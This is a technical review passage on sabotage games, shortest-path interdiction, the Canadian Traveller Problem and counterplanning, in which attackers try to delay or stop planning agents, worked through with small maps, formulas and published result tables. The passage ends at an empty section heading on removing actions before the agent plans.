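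On the S–A–T map, the runner starts one step from T, and her only move that is certain to win is to take the direct road immediately. An agent that follows the shortest route by distance goes to A instead, because that route is one unit shorter. The blocker then deletes A–T, the agent goes back to S, and the blocker deletes S–T, so the agent loses.

A second edge into the goal can also let the runner win. Suppose the only roads are one from S to A and two parallel roads from A to the goal, T. The runner moves to A, the blocker deletes one of the parallel roads, and the runner takes the other. Gierasimczuk and Thoft note that researchers often study sabotage games on networks with parallel edges because simple graphs put the runner at such a disadvantage.

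### Running without a destination

Some agents only need to keep moving, such as a patrol robot inspecting as many places as it can. Jakovac, Klavžar and colleagues (2026) studied this version in *Maker-Breaker Sabotage Game*. The runner chooses where to start and tries to visit as many points as possible without crossing the same edge twice. After each of her moves, the blocker deletes one edge.

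On a line or ring of points, however long, the agent visits only two, because the blocker deletes the next edge after the agent crosses the first, and the agent can't go back. In a complete network, where an edge joins every pair of points, the agent can visit all but one. The blocker picks a point the agent hasn't reached and, after each move, deletes the edge from the agent's new position to that point. Protecting two points this way would take two deletions per move.

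Trees, which are networks without loops, fall in between. Whenever the runner reaches a fork with two equally good branches, the blocker can spoil one and she takes the other. With only one good branch, the blocker spoils that. So what counts is how long she can keep finding two good branches in a row. Jakovac and colleagues proved that the number of points she can visit is

$$h + 1 \quad\text{or}\quad h + 2,$$

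where $h$ is the height of a complete binary tree contained in the network, that is, one that forks in two at every level. The larger figure applies if the root of that tree has an extra neighbour from which she can start, and she picks whichever tree gives the best total. A complete binary tree with 127 points has a height of 6, and the runner can visit just 7 of them. In a complete network of the same size she can visit 126. Both networks are fully connected at the start, so connectivity alone is a poor guide to how well an agent can keep going under attack. It needs at least two useful continuations wherever it might find itself.

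### Why a small cut can fail against a moving runner

Gierasimczuk and Thoft give an example in which the live blocker needs more deletions than an offline attacker. The network has a start $s$, a goal $t$ and three other points $u$, $v$ and $w$, joined by seven edges: $s$–$u$, $s$–$w$, $u$–$v$, $w$–$v$, $u$–$t$, $w$–$t$ and $v$–$t$. The minimum cut between $s$ and $t$ has two edges, $s$–$u$ and $s$–$w$, so an offline attacker with two deletions can trap the runner at the start.

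A live blocker might try to delete the same two edges one at a time. But the runner moves first, and one step takes her past the cut. Suppose she goes to $u$. She is now next to the goal, so the blocker has to delete $u$–$t$ or lose on the next move. The rest of the game goes like this:

| Runner moves to | Blocker must delete | Edges still leading to $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ | $u$–$t$ | $v$–$t$, $w$–$t$ |
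| $v$ | $v$–$t$ | $w$–$t$ |
| $w$ | $w$–$t$ | none |

Each of the blocker's replies is forced, so the blocker must delete edges for at least three rounds to stop this runner. Three rounds are enough because only three edges lead into the goal. Gierasimczuk and Thoft call this number the dynamic minimum cut, as opposed to the static cut of two.

With two deletions in total, an offline attacker stops the runner, but a live blocker limited to one deletion per turn only delays her, and she reaches $t$ in four moves instead of two. The outcome is the same if the blocker goes first. If the blocker starts by deleting $s$–$u$, for example, the runner goes to $w$, the blocker has to use the second deletion on $w$–$t$, and she reaches $t$ through $v$.

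The count of three deletions depends on edges that the runner can cross in both directions. Gierasimczuk and Thoft describe their graphs as directed, but if every edge in this example led only towards the goal, the runner at $v$ could not reach $w$ and two deletions would be enough.

The live blocker does worse here because of the limit on deletions per turn. If the blocker could make both deletions before the runner left $s$, it could carry out the offline attack, so acting live would be at least as good as acting in advance.

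### An attacker who has to travel

The classic game also lets the blocker delete any edge in the network. *On the complexity of sabotage games for network security* (Raju, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2023) replaces this blocker with a saboteur that must move through the network too, possibly along different edges from the traveller's. After each move, the saboteur can disable the point it left or the point it reached. The traveller loses by stepping onto a disabled point.

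In one scenario, a message has to travel through an internet provider's routers into a company's network while an intruder disables routers. If the intruder can disable only one, the message can still get through if the sender can see which routers are down, or at least the state of adjacent ones. Without this information, no routing strategy guarantees delivery. With a second intruder inside the company's network, the intruders can block the message even if the sender sees everything.

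These restrictions also affect how hard the game is to solve. Raju and colleagues show that, for any fixed number of deletions, a traveller who sees all the disabled points can find a winning strategy, if one exists, in polynomial time. This is because a position consists of the two players' locations and a short list of disabled points, so there are only polynomially many positions. The problem becomes PSPACE-complete if the traveller can't see any disabled points, and EXPTIME-complete if the traveller sees only adjacent ones. No polynomial-time algorithm can exist for the EXPTIME-complete case. Partial sight is the hardest case because a good strategy must cover every possible sequence of sightings.

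### Attacking roads as the agent reaches them

In dynamic shortest-path interdiction, the attacker tries to lengthen the agent's journey, whereas in sabotage games it tries to stop the agent from arriving. Sefair and Smith's *Dynamic shortest-path interdiction* (2016) introduced this game. The attacker can lengthen a limited number of roads, and can do so whenever the agent reaches a new place. The agent can still use an attacked road at its new length.

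The attacker moves first at every stop. It attacks any number of roads, possibly none, within a budget of $b$ attacks for the whole journey. The agent sees which roads have been attacked, knows how many attacks remain, and crosses one road. Play continues until the agent reaches its destination. This attacker can use its entire budget in one turn, unlike the blocker in a sabotage game.

The attacker only needs to attack roads that start at the agent's current position. It can leave any road further ahead until the agent gets there, and attacking early would only give the agent a chance to take another route.

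The value of a position is the cost of the rest of the journey if both sides play as well as possible. Smith (2016), in *Mathematical Approaches to WMD Defense and Vulnerability Assessments of Dynamic Networks*, gives it as a recursion. If $D$ is the set of roads the attacker has already hit and $i$ is the agent's position, the value is

$$V(D,i) = \max_{D'} \; \min_{j} \; \bigl[\, c_{ij}(D \cup D') + V(D \cup D', j) \,\bigr]$$

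and it is 0 at the destination. Here $D'$ is a set of new attacks that the remaining budget allows, $j$ runs over the places the agent can go next, and $c_{ij}(D \cup D')$ is the cost of the road to $j$ after the new attacks. The attacker picks $D'$ to make the result as large as possible, knowing that the agent will then pick $j$ to make it as small as possible.

Suppose the attacker on the S–A–T map has one attack, which adds 4 to the cost of a road. If the agent reaches A before the attacker has used it, the attacker uses it on A–T, which then costs 5. Going back to S and taking the direct road costs 1 + 3 = 4, so the agent does that, and the value at A is 4.

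When the agent is at S and the attacker waits, the route through A totals 1 + 4 = 5 and the direct road totals 3, so the agent takes the direct road. If the attacker hits S–A immediately, the agent can still take the direct road for 3. If it hits the direct road, it has no attack left, and the agent goes through A for 2. The best the attacker can achieve is therefore 3, the same as by attacking before departure. An agent that always takes the shortest visible route would go to A and end up with a total of 5. On this map, the attacker gains from waiting only if the agent doesn't expect it to wait.

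### Static, dynamic and route-first attacks compared

A careful agent can't always cancel the attacker's advantage. Smith compares three games on a network with a start $s$, a destination $t$ and three intermediate points, where the attacker can attack two roads. Each attack adds a fixed amount to a road's cost. The road from point 1 to $t$, for example, costs 4 normally and 12 after an attack.

| Order of play | Final cost |
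|---|---|
| Attacker hits both roads, then the agent chooses a route | 8 |
| Attacker and agent take turns | 10 |
| Agent commits to a route, then the attacker hits two roads | 13 |

In the turn-taking game, the attacker does nothing at first, and the agent moves to point 1. The attacker then attacks the road from 1 to $t$. The agent goes next to point 3 rather than point 2, the obvious alternative, because at point 2 the attacker would use its one remaining attack on the road from 2 to $t$, leaving the agent with no good route to $t$. The attacker uses that last attack on the road from 3 to $t$ instead, so the agent returns to point 1 and travels safely through point 2.

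The agent goes to point 3 to make the attacker use the last attack somewhere harmless, even though the trip brings the agent no closer to $t$. A shortest-path planner would never produce this detour, because a shortest route never visits the same place twice when road lengths are fixed and positive.

The order of the three results holds on every network. The turn-taking attacker does at least as well as the static attacker because it can make all the same attacks at the start. The turn-taking agent can choose a route and keep to it regardless of attacks, so it does at least as well as an agent that has to commit first. Smith also shows that requiring the attacker to make more of its attacks before departure never raises the final cost. Sefair and Smith use the static and route-first games to bound the value of the dynamic game, which is much harder to calculate exactly.

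Sometimes the attacker does best by holding an attack back and never using it. In another of Smith's examples, the attacker has two attacks and immediately uses one on the road from $s$ to point 2. The agent goes to point 2 anyway. A short route leads from there through point 3, but the agent takes the longer direct road to $t$, because the attacker could still strike at point 3. If the attacker used the second attack at point 2, the agent could safely take the short route. An offline attacker can't make this kind of threat, because it has no attacks left by the time the agent sets out.

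### The difficulty of playing well

Finding the best play in this game is NP-hard, and so is the static most-vital-arcs problem. The exact method has to calculate a value for every combination of the agent's position and a set of attacked roads. On a network with 20 points and 271 roads, an attacker with three attacks can choose about 3.3 million sets of roads, which makes about 66 million combinations.

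The problem becomes much easier if the agent can never return to a place it has left, which rules out the doubling back that saved the runner in the sabotage game. Every attacked road starts at a place the agent has visited, so it will never reach those roads again, and the calculation only has to track how many attacks remain. Sefair and Smith's algorithm for such networks runs in polynomial time.

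Bochkarev and Smith (2024), in *Monte Carlo tree search for dynamic shortest-path interdiction*, looked for a faster approximate method. Their method builds a tree of possible moves and replies, and estimates the value of each new branch by playing out the rest of the game at random. It mostly explores the branches that look best for whichever side is to move, and discards branches that can't be part of the best play. After ten rounds, it makes a move and starts again from the new position.

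A comparison of the approximate and exact methods covered 30 networks of up to 20 points, with one, two and three attacks. On the five densest 20-point networks, the exact method took about 3 seconds with two attacks but 30 to 42 minutes with three. The approximate method took less than 10 seconds on each. It produced the same journey cost as the exact method in 82 of the 90 combinations of network and number of attacks. A live attacker has to decide before the agent moves on, so this difference in speed could determine whether the attack is practical.

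According to the exact method, the agent's cost in one of the 20-point networks was 27 with one attack, 40 with two and 47 with three. But in six of the 30 networks, the second and third attacks did no additional damage.

Some attackers can respond between trips but not during them, for instance because they see a smuggler's route on satellite images only after the trip. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (Ketkov and Prokopyev, 2018) models an attacker that begins with an incomplete map and learns about a road when the agent uses it. Before each trip, the attacker blocks the most damaging $k$ roads it knows of. An agent that always takes the shortest open route reveals its best roads immediately. The paper's alternative is to sometimes take a longer route early on so that the attacker learns less. In simulations, this consistently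 reduced the total length of the routes taken over several trips. Finding the best such plan is NP-hard even for two trips.

### Searching for the open route

In dynamic interdiction, the attacker gains both by reacting to the agent and by hiding its attacks until the agent arrives. These two advantages can be separated in the Canadian Traveller Problem, because even blockages fixed in advance stay hidden until the traveller reaches them.

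Suppose $k + 1$ separate routes connect a start to a destination. The first leg of each route has length 1, and the second has negligible length. The attacker may block the second leg of $k$ routes, so one route always stays open. A traveller who knew which one would travel a distance of about 1. Any other traveller has to walk down a route to find out whether it is open, and walk back if it isn't.

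Suppose the traveller tries the routes in a fixed order that the attacker knows, and the attacker blocks the first $k$. The traveller makes $k$ wasted round trips of length 2 and then reaches the destination on the last route, for a total of $2k + 1$. With four blockages and five routes, the total is 9.

Now suppose the traveller shuffles the routes before setting out, and the attacker has to place the blockages without seeing the result. The open route is equally likely to be in any position in the order. If it is in position $j$, the traveller makes $j - 1$ wasted round trips and pays $2(j-1) + 1 = 2j - 1$. The average over all positions is

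$$\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{j=1}^{k+1} (2j-1) = \frac{(k+1)^2}{k+1} = k+1.$$

With five routes the average falls from 9 to 5. The worst case is still 9, and it happens one time in five.

An attacker who can block a route as the traveller arrives doesn't have to guess which one the traveller will try. It starts with every route open. When the traveller reaches the end of a route's first leg, the attacker closes the second leg, and it does this $k$ times. The traveller travels a total of $2k + 1$ whatever order it tries the routes in, so shuffling them doesn't help.

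| | Fixed order, known to the attacker | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Blockages fixed in advance | $2k + 1$ | $k + 1$ on average |
| Blocks each route on arrival | $2k + 1$ | $2k + 1$ |

On this map, being able to adapt gains the attacker $k$ units of distance if the traveller chooses at random, but nothing if the traveller's order is predictable.

No randomised strategy can do better than $k + 1$ here. If the attacker picks the open route at random, every search order averages $k + 1$, and so does any mixture of orders. Any mixture must therefore average at least $k + 1$ on some placement of the blockages.

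For travellers who don't randomise, the figure of $2k + 1$ applies beyond this map. Chernyshev and colleagues cite a proof by Westphal that, for every deterministic strategy, there is some map on which the traveller covers at least $2k + 1$ times the best possible distance. A simple strategy called REPOSITION never exceeds that ratio. The traveller follows the shortest route that might still be open and, on meeting a blockage, returns to the start before trying again. Each failed attempt covers at most the length of the best open route in each direction, because the traveller would otherwise have tried that route already. With at most $k$ failed attempts and one successful trip, the total is at most $2k + 1$ times that length. GREEDY avoids the return trips by replanning from wherever the traveller meets the blockage, but on some maps its ratio grows exponentially with $k$.

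### Rehearsing against a predictable agent

The same entry appears twice in the table's left-hand column because an oblivious adversary who knows a deterministic agent's algorithm can simulate the agent's journey beforehand. The hidden blockage and the live removal were equally harmful on the S–A–T map for the same reason.

This works against any such agent, as long as the adaptive attack closes only roads that the agent has not yet seen. The oblivious attacker first simulates the adaptive attack on a copy of the algorithm, lists every road it closes, and secretly closes them all before the real journey. At each stop the real agent finds the same roads open and closed as the copy did, so it makes the same moves and both attacks are equally effective.

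The agent's whole behaviour has to be predictable, not just its planning algorithm. If a robot's sensor readings vary slightly between runs, after a few steps the rehearsal may no longer match what the robot does.

Hidden closures also explain why the attacker in Smith's example gained more by taking turns than by attacking in advance, even though neither side chose at random. The static attacker had to show both attacks before the agent left, which held the cost to 8. In the turn-taking game, the attacker hit one road when the agent first reached point 1 and another when it first reached point 3. If the attacker had secretly made the same two attacks before the agent left, an agent following the same strategy would have made the same journey at the same cost of 10, so the attacker's entire gain in this example came from the agent discovering the attacks late. The threat at point 3 in Smith's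 other example is different, because the agent accepts a higher travel cost to avoid an attack that the attacker never makes.

### Blockages on a city grid

Parallel routes suit the attacker unusually well because a single blockage wastes an entire round trip. On a street grid, the traveller can often go round the block. Chernyshev and colleagues studied grids with street segments of equal length and no large holes. Their strategy travels at most a constant times $\sqrt{k}$ as far as the best open route, and they proved that no deterministic strategy can achieve a slower rate of growth. On parallel routes, the ratio grows in proportion to $k$.

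Their proof of the lower limit shows why the attacker has to work harder on a grid. In an example grid ten blocks on each side, the start is at the top left and the destination is at the bottom right. The attacker uses 90 blockages to close every north–south segment except those on the two outer edges, which turns the eleven east–west streets into long corridors. It then uses another 10 to close the far end of every corridor but one.

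The traveller has to walk almost the full width of the square to find out whether a corridor is open. If the traveller's strategy is deterministic and the attacker knows it, the attacker can leave open only the corridor that the traveller will try last. The traveller then covers at least 200 blocks, while the best route has 20, so the ratio is at least 10, the square root of the 100 blockages. With the same number of blockages on parallel routes, the attacker could force a ratio of 201. On the grid, the attacker uses most of its blockages to build walls that stop the traveller from leaving a dead end by the nearest side street.

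GREEDY, which simply replans at each blockage, doesn't secure this advantage. Xu and colleagues found earlier that it travels at most three times the best distance on rectangular grids if there are few enough blockages relative to the distance between start and destination. Chernyshev and colleagues show that it does much worse when there are more blockages. They put the start and destination three blocks apart with a wall between them. GREEDY turns along the wall and tries to cross at every junction, because the shortest route that might be open always seems to be one block further on. With 100 blockages it walks 201 blocks, although a route of 5 blocks is open in the other direction.

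The DOUBLING-FOLLOWWALL strategy gives the traveller a distance allowance so that it doesn't go a long way in one direction when there may be a short detour in the other. The traveller explores along the walls within that allowance and doubles it if the attempt fails.

The improvement depends on both assumptions about the grid. If street segments can have any length, the attacker can use very long ones to discourage detours, leaving what is effectively a set of parallel routes. Large holes in the grid have the same effect. In either case, there is a map on which the attacker can make any deterministic strategy travel at least $2k - 1$ times the best distance.

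## Predicting the agent's goal and acting first

The attackers in sabotage and interdiction games know where the agent is going. Police chasing a fugitive usually have to infer the destination from the fugitive's movements. They also act at the same pace as the fugitive, and may have to drive to a road before they can close it. Watching for longer improves their guess but leaves them less time to act on it.

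Planning to stop another agent from reaching its goal is called counterplanning, a name that goes back to a 1981 paper by Jaime Carbonell. Most early systems relied on rules written for one subject, such as politics or the game of Go. *Counterplanning using Goal Recognition and Landmarks* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that works on any planning instance in which the attacker can affect facts the agent needs. The attacker knows the agent's initial state and possible actions and has a list of goals the agent might be pursuing but, unlike Vie and colleagues' black-box attacker, isn't told which one is real.

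### Inferring the goal

*Anticipatory Counterplanning* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a police chase. A terrorist wants to leave a city by bus, train or plane, and must first call a partner from a phone booth that the police haven't tapped. The police see every move she makes but don't know which exit she has chosen.

In the worked example, the city is a five-by-five grid. The terrorist starts at (1,1) and a patrol car at (5,2). The airport is at (5,1), and the bus and train stations are at (1,5) and (5,5). A river forces anyone heading for either station through a corridor of three squares, (3,2), (3,3) and (3,4). The patrol car can block a square by driving onto it.

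Working out an agent's goal from its actions is called goal recognition. A common method asks how far the observed actions are out of the way for each possible goal. As *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes it, a planner finds the best plan for a goal, then the best plan for the same goal that includes the observed actions. A large difference in cost suggests that the agent wants something else. Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, turn the difference into a probability with a formula from Ramírez and Geffner:

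$$P(g \mid o) = \alpha \, \frac{e^{-\beta d(g)}}{1 + e^{-\beta d(g)}}$$

Here $d(g)$ is the extra cost of reaching goal $g$ given the observations $o$, $\beta$ sets how heavily detours count, and $\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the terrorist first moves north, to (1,2). This move is on a shortest route to both stations, so $d$ is 0 for each. If the direct way to the airport is clear, the move adds two steps to that journey, one away and one back. With $\beta = 1$ and three equally likely goals at the start, the probability of the airport falls from 33% to 11%, and the other two rise to 45% each. The counterplanning method keeps only the most likely goals, so the police now ignore the airport, even though there is still an 11% chance that she is going there.

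### Facts that every plan needs

The attacker next looks for landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan for a goal. In the police chase, "(3,2) is free" is a landmark for both stations, because every route to either one passes through (3,2), which must be free when the terrorist gets there. In the cargo swap, "cargo 1 is in plane 1" is not a landmark, because plane 2 could carry the cargo instead.

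If the attacker destroys one of a goal's landmarks in time and the agent can't restore it, every plan for that goal fails. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which plan the agent is following. If all the likely goals share the landmark, the attacker doesn't need to know the agent's real goal either. Finding every landmark can be as hard as planning itself, but fast methods find many of them.

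The attacker's deadline changed between the two papers. In the 2018 paper, the attacker had to destroy a landmark before the agent could first make it true. This excluded facts that were true from the start, even if the agent would need them much later. For instance, when a robot arm stacks blocks to spell words, an attacker can spoil a block by painting its top. The top starts unpainted, so the 2018 deadline excludes this attack, even though it would work until the arm has finished with the block. The 2022 paper moves the deadline later, to the earliest point at which any optimal plan for any of the likely goals stops needing the fact.

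The attacker then repeats these steps:

1. Observe the agent's latest action and work out which goals are most likely.
2. Find the landmarks those goals share, and keep the ones it can destroy before the deadline.
3. Choose one, perhaps the nearest, and plan how to destroy it.
4. If there is nothing to choose from, wait for another action and try again.

### Why waiting can lose the race

At the start of the police chase, the three goals share no useful landmark, so an attacker following these steps does nothing. The table shows how this inaction puts the attacker at a disadvantage. It counts the moves to each corridor square, assuming no obstacle forces a detour.

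| | (3,2) | (3,3) | (3,4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist, at the start | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Terrorist, after one move north | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Patrol, if it waits | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Patrol, if it moves to (4,2) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The patrol starts one move closer than the terrorist to every square in the corridor. If it spends that move watching, it learns that she is probably heading for one of the stations, but it can then only reach each square at the same time as she does, which is too late to block her. Pozanco and colleagues confirm that no counterplan exists at that point. If the patrol has already moved to (4,2), it can block (3,2) on its next turn.

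The 2018 experiments show the same effect across whole sets of problems. The attacker watched between 10% and 70% of the agent's plan before acting. For an attacker using an optimal planner to recognize the goal, the table gives the share of problems in which the attacker identified the goal, then the share in which it stopped the agent. Each domain had only ten problems, so a difference of 0.1 is one problem.

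| Plan observed | Deliveries | Blocks | Grid with locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.3 / 0.1 |
| 30% | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.3 / 0.6 | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| 50% | 0.7 / 0.8 | 0.5 / 0.8 | 0.1 / 0.3 |
| 70% | 0.9 / 0.6 | 0.8 / 0.7 | 0.3 / 0.0 |

In the delivery problems, the attacker could break a truck or a plane. When it watched 70% of the plan instead of 50%, it identified the goal in two more problems but stopped the agent in two fewer. In the blocks problems, it often stopped the agent despite guessing the wrong goal, because that goal shared a landmark with the right one.

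The attacker did worst on the grid, where it had to steal a key or change a lock. It needed an average of 4.5 actions there, compared with one in every other domain, and it also recognized goals poorly. Pozanco and colleagues (2018) didn't test beyond 70% because the method gets worse quickly as the agent uses up its landmarks.

Some domains didn't show this trade-off. In a computer-intrusion domain, the attacker identified the goal and stopped the agent in every problem, no matter how long it watched the agent.

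### Moving before the goal is clear

The 2022 method has the attacker move while it is still unsure. It heads for a centroid, the state with the lowest average cost of reaching a set of possible targets. Here the targets are the landmarks of each likely goal, including those that the goals don't share. The attacker lists the landmarks it could destroy in time for each goal, and weights each one by how often it appears:

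$$w_i = \frac{\text{number of times landmark } i \text{ appears}}{\text{length of the whole list}}$$

In the police chase, the list has nine entries. Each of the three exits appears once, so its weight is 1/9. Each of the three corridor squares appears twice, once for the bus and once for the train, so its weight is 2/9.

If no obstacles lengthen the patrol's routes, its weighted average distance to these six squares is 29/9 moves (about 3.2) from its starting position and 24/9 (about 2.7) from (4,2). The lowest value is 16/9 (about 1.8), at (3,3) in the middle of the corridor. The patrol therefore moves to (4,2), planning only this one move because the next observation may change the list. When the terrorist goes north, the bus and train become the most likely goals, the corridor squares become shared landmarks, and the patrol drives onto (3,2).

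If she had been heading for the airport, the patrol would have done better to drive one square south and block it at once. Moving to (4,2) leaves the patrol two moves from the airport. It would still get there first, since she would need at least three more moves after her first step, but with a smaller margin the wasted move could let her escape. Pozanco and colleagues acknowledge that moving towards the centroid can make some problems unsolvable, but say that it maximises the chance of stopping the agent on average.

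That claim is too strong, because a short average distance doesn't guarantee that the attacker can reach any of the targets in time. Suppose two exits are ten steps apart on a straight road, and the agent reveals which one it is heading for when it is four steps away. Every point between the exits averages five steps from them, so the centroid rule rates them all equally. But an attacker in the middle always arrives one step too late, while an attacker who waits at one exit succeeds half the time.

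### What anticipation gained

Pozanco and colleagues compared four attackers on 100 random problems in each of four domains. One waited until it had a counterplan, one moved towards the centroid, one moved at random, and one headed for a randomly chosen landmark. The table shows the share of agents each attacker stopped, with the spread as printed in the paper.

| Domain | Waits | Centroid | Random moves | Random landmark |
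|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police control | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.4 ± 0.2 |
| Blocks-words | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.7 ± 0.1 | 0.4 ± 0.3 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |
| Rovers and martians | 0.7 ± 0.2 | 0.8 ± 0.1 | 0.7 ± 0.3 | 0.8 ± 0.1 |
| Hiring | 0.7 ± 0.2 | 0.9 ± 0.1 | 0.7 ± 0.3 | 0.8 ± 0.2 |

The paper describes the spreads as standard deviations over the problems. That can't be right if each problem counts as 1 for a stopped agent and 0 otherwise, because a success rate of 0.5 would then have a standard deviation of 0.5, not 0.2. With 100 problems in each domain, the standard error of the difference between two of these rates is roughly 0.05 to 0.07. The gains from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.7 to 0.9 are well above that, but the gain from 0.7 to 0.8 in the rovers domain could be chance.

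Random movement beat waiting in only one domain, so most of the gain came from moving in a useful direction. Moving toward a randomly chosen landmark achieved part of that gain, and all of it in the rovers domain.

The domains probably differ because of how much preparation the attacker needs. In the rovers domain, a martian tries to ruin a robot's experiments and can travel between any two places in one action, so it loses little by waiting. In blocks-words, the attacker has to carry paint from one room to another before it can spoil a block. It can do much of this before it knows which word the arm is spelling.

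Anticipating the goal also stopped some agents earlier. In the hiring domain, the agents stopped by the centroid attacker had completed 30% of their plans on average, compared with 50% for those stopped by the waiting attacker. In police control, the averages were 60% and 80%. The centroid attacker's plans in police control were longer, at 7.2 actions compared with the waiting attacker's 2.4, partly because the centroid attacker succeeded on harder problems.

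In the simulation, the agent waited for its next turn while the attacker computed, which took the centroid attacker between 40 and 62 seconds per round on average. Against an agent that keeps moving, a delay that long could cancel the benefit of acting early.

### How early a goal becomes clear

Recent goal-recognition systems are much faster, but they still need to see a large part of the plan. The usual measure is convergence, the share of the plan during which the system has the right goal and keeps it until the end. If a system identifies the right goal after the first of six actions, switches to a wrong one, and is right from the fourth action onwards, its convergence is 3/6.

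Serina, Chiari and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Goal Recognition through Deep Learning*, trained a neural network for each of six planning domains. Average convergence was 56%, so the agent had typically completed a little under half its plan before the network settled on the right goal. Domain averages ranged from 44% for stacking blocks to 72% for air travel. An older system based on landmarks reached 51%. The network updated its guess in 6 milliseconds, compared with 920 milliseconds for the older system.

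Better recognition can't remove all of the delay, because plans for different goals may begin the same way. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) measures this with worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take before revealing its goal. In the police chase, the terrorist can make the same first five moves whether she wants the bus or the train. But the patrol can block the corridor after seeing only one move, because it doesn't need to know which of the two she wants. Convergence therefore understates how early an attacker can act when the likely goals share a landmark.

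The number of goals a system names also matters. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested language models without training them for the task. Given 10% of a plan, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B included the right goal in its answer 67% of the time, compared with 45% for a landmark method. But it named 4.9 goals on average, while the landmark method named 1.3. A counterplanner would struggle to use the longer list because five goals are less likely than one or two to share a landmark.

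Another model, GPT-4o, identified the goal correctly 44% of the time after seeing 10% of the plan's actions and 45% after seeing all of them, so an attacker relying on it would gain almost nothing by waiting. The tests sampled actions from the whole plan, including its end, so the 10% figures probably overstate what an observer could infer from the first tenth.

### When the attacker's assumptions fail

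The counterplanning experiments assume that the attacker sees every action. Zhang and colleagues tested observers that could see only a five-by-five patch of a grid and had to move to keep the agent in view. On a 20-by-20 grid with three possible goals, an observer that planned its moves by tree search had a convergence of 0.51 when it started three squares from the agent and 0.12 when it started ten squares away. The share of goals it had identified by the end fell from 86% to 30%. For a simpler observer, which always headed for the agent's most likely position, that share fell from 80% to 60%.

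These observers could cross obstacles and had no other task. An attacker would also have to get close to a landmark, and the best place to watch from may be a poor place to attack from. Seeing no one is still informative. If nobody appears on the road to the airport, the airport becomes a less likely goal.

In *Mitigating Deception and Interference in Online Goal Recognition Systems*, Serina, Chiari and colleagues found that an intruder who interfered with the observations did far less harm to two recognition systems than an agent that deliberately hid its goal. When the intruder tried to hide each of the agent's actions with a probability of 10% to 20%, average convergence fell from 41.7% to 36.5% for one system and from 46.5% to 42.7% for the other. When the intruder replaced actions with false ones, it fell further, to 33.9% and 39.5%.

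The attacker also assumes that the real goal is on its list. If the terrorist has a boat waiting, the police will still pick whichever of the three exits best fits her movements, and may block a route she doesn't need. They could stop her only if the boat happened to share a landmark with the exit they guessed. A related difficulty is that most methods have to set up a new recognition problem whenever someone adds a goal. *GRAML*, a 2025 framework for recognising goals that change over time, addresses this.

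A longer list of possible destinations can make the attack slower and less likely to succeed. In the 2018 experiments, an attacker who had seen half the plan stopped 8 of 10 fugitives on a small map with four possible destinations, but only 4 of 10 on a larger map with ten. Goal recognition took 5 seconds on the small map and 307 seconds on the large one. The size of the map may account for some of the difference.

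An agent that doesn't take an optimal route can unintentionally mislead the attacker. If the terrorist goes north only because she prefers a phone booth there, the police rule out the airport too soon. The 2022 algorithm makes this worse because it stops observing once it has found a counterplan. The deadline for destroying a landmark is also based on optimal plans, so an agent following a suboptimal plan may finish with the landmark before the attacker arrives. The 2022 experiment couldn't reveal these problems because every agent followed an optimal plan.

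Those agents also never changed their plans or goals. Replanning for the same goal wouldn't help an agent that had permanently lost a landmark, but choosing another goal might. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) describes planners that can change goals during execution, weighing how close a new goal is to the old one, how well it fits the actions already taken, and how much effort it would take to reach. Against such an agent, the attacker would have to start again with a new set of landmarks and less time, so the success rates in the table would probably be lower.

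They would also be lower if agents could restore what the attacker destroys. For example, a rover that loses a sample might collect another, so the theft would only delay it. In the police chase, the patrol blocks (3,2) only while it stays there. If the terrorist turns back towards the airport, the patrol must either let her go or leave the corridor to cut her off, which reopens the way to the bus and the train.

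## One removal method tested before planning and during execution

In *Adversarial Planning*, the attacker already knows the agent's goal, whereas counterplanning attackers have to infer it. But the planning instance is too large to test every removal, so Vie and colleagues collected damaging removals from small problems and looked for similar situations in large ones. They used this method both before planners had started and while agents were carrying out their plans.

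### Building a table of damaging removals

The attacker first generates small random problems of the same kind as the target. It uses brute force to find the most damaging single removal in each one, and saves that removal with its surroundings. Vie and colleagues call the saved piece a window.

In a maze, a window is a three-by-three block of squares, and the removal puts a wall on the centre square. In problems written in STRIPS, a window is a sequence of four states joined by three actions, and the removal deletes the last action. One window from the air cargo domain ends with plane 2 unloading cargo 5 at Phoenix. Without that action, the cargo stays on the plane and planning fails.

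This window is no use in a problem with different cargoes and airports, so the attacker makes it more general before saving it. It starts by deleting every fact that stays true throughout. If $S_1, \dots, S_4$ are the four states, each a set of facts, the attacker computes

$$\Delta = S_1 \cap S_2 \cap S_3 \cap S_4, \qquad \hat{S}_i = S_i \setminus \Delta$$

and keeps only the reduced states $\hat{S}_i$. If another plane sat at Phoenix the whole time, this step would drop it from the window.

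The attacker then checks whether the table already contains an equivalent window. Two windows are equivalent if they use the same action templates and consistently renaming the objects turns one into the other. For example, taking cargo 1 from SFO to JFK in plane 1 is equivalent to taking cargo 2 from JFK to SFO in plane 2. Maze windows are equivalent if one is a rotation of the other. If the attacker finds an equivalent window, it adds one to that window's count instead of saving a new entry.

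Finally, the attacker discards windows with low counts, because a removal that did damage in only one of a thousand practice problems probably depended on some peculiarity of that problem. Window size is also a compromise, since a larger window matches less often but is more likely to do damage when it matches. Vie and colleagues chose the sizes by trial.

Some of the resulting tables were tiny. For Barman, in which a robot mixes drinks, 200 practice problems produced five windows. For Openstacks, a factory scheduling domain, 10 practice problems produced 34. The published algorithm saves at most one window per problem, so the Openstacks table must come from a variant that saves several.

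### Removing actions before the agent plans

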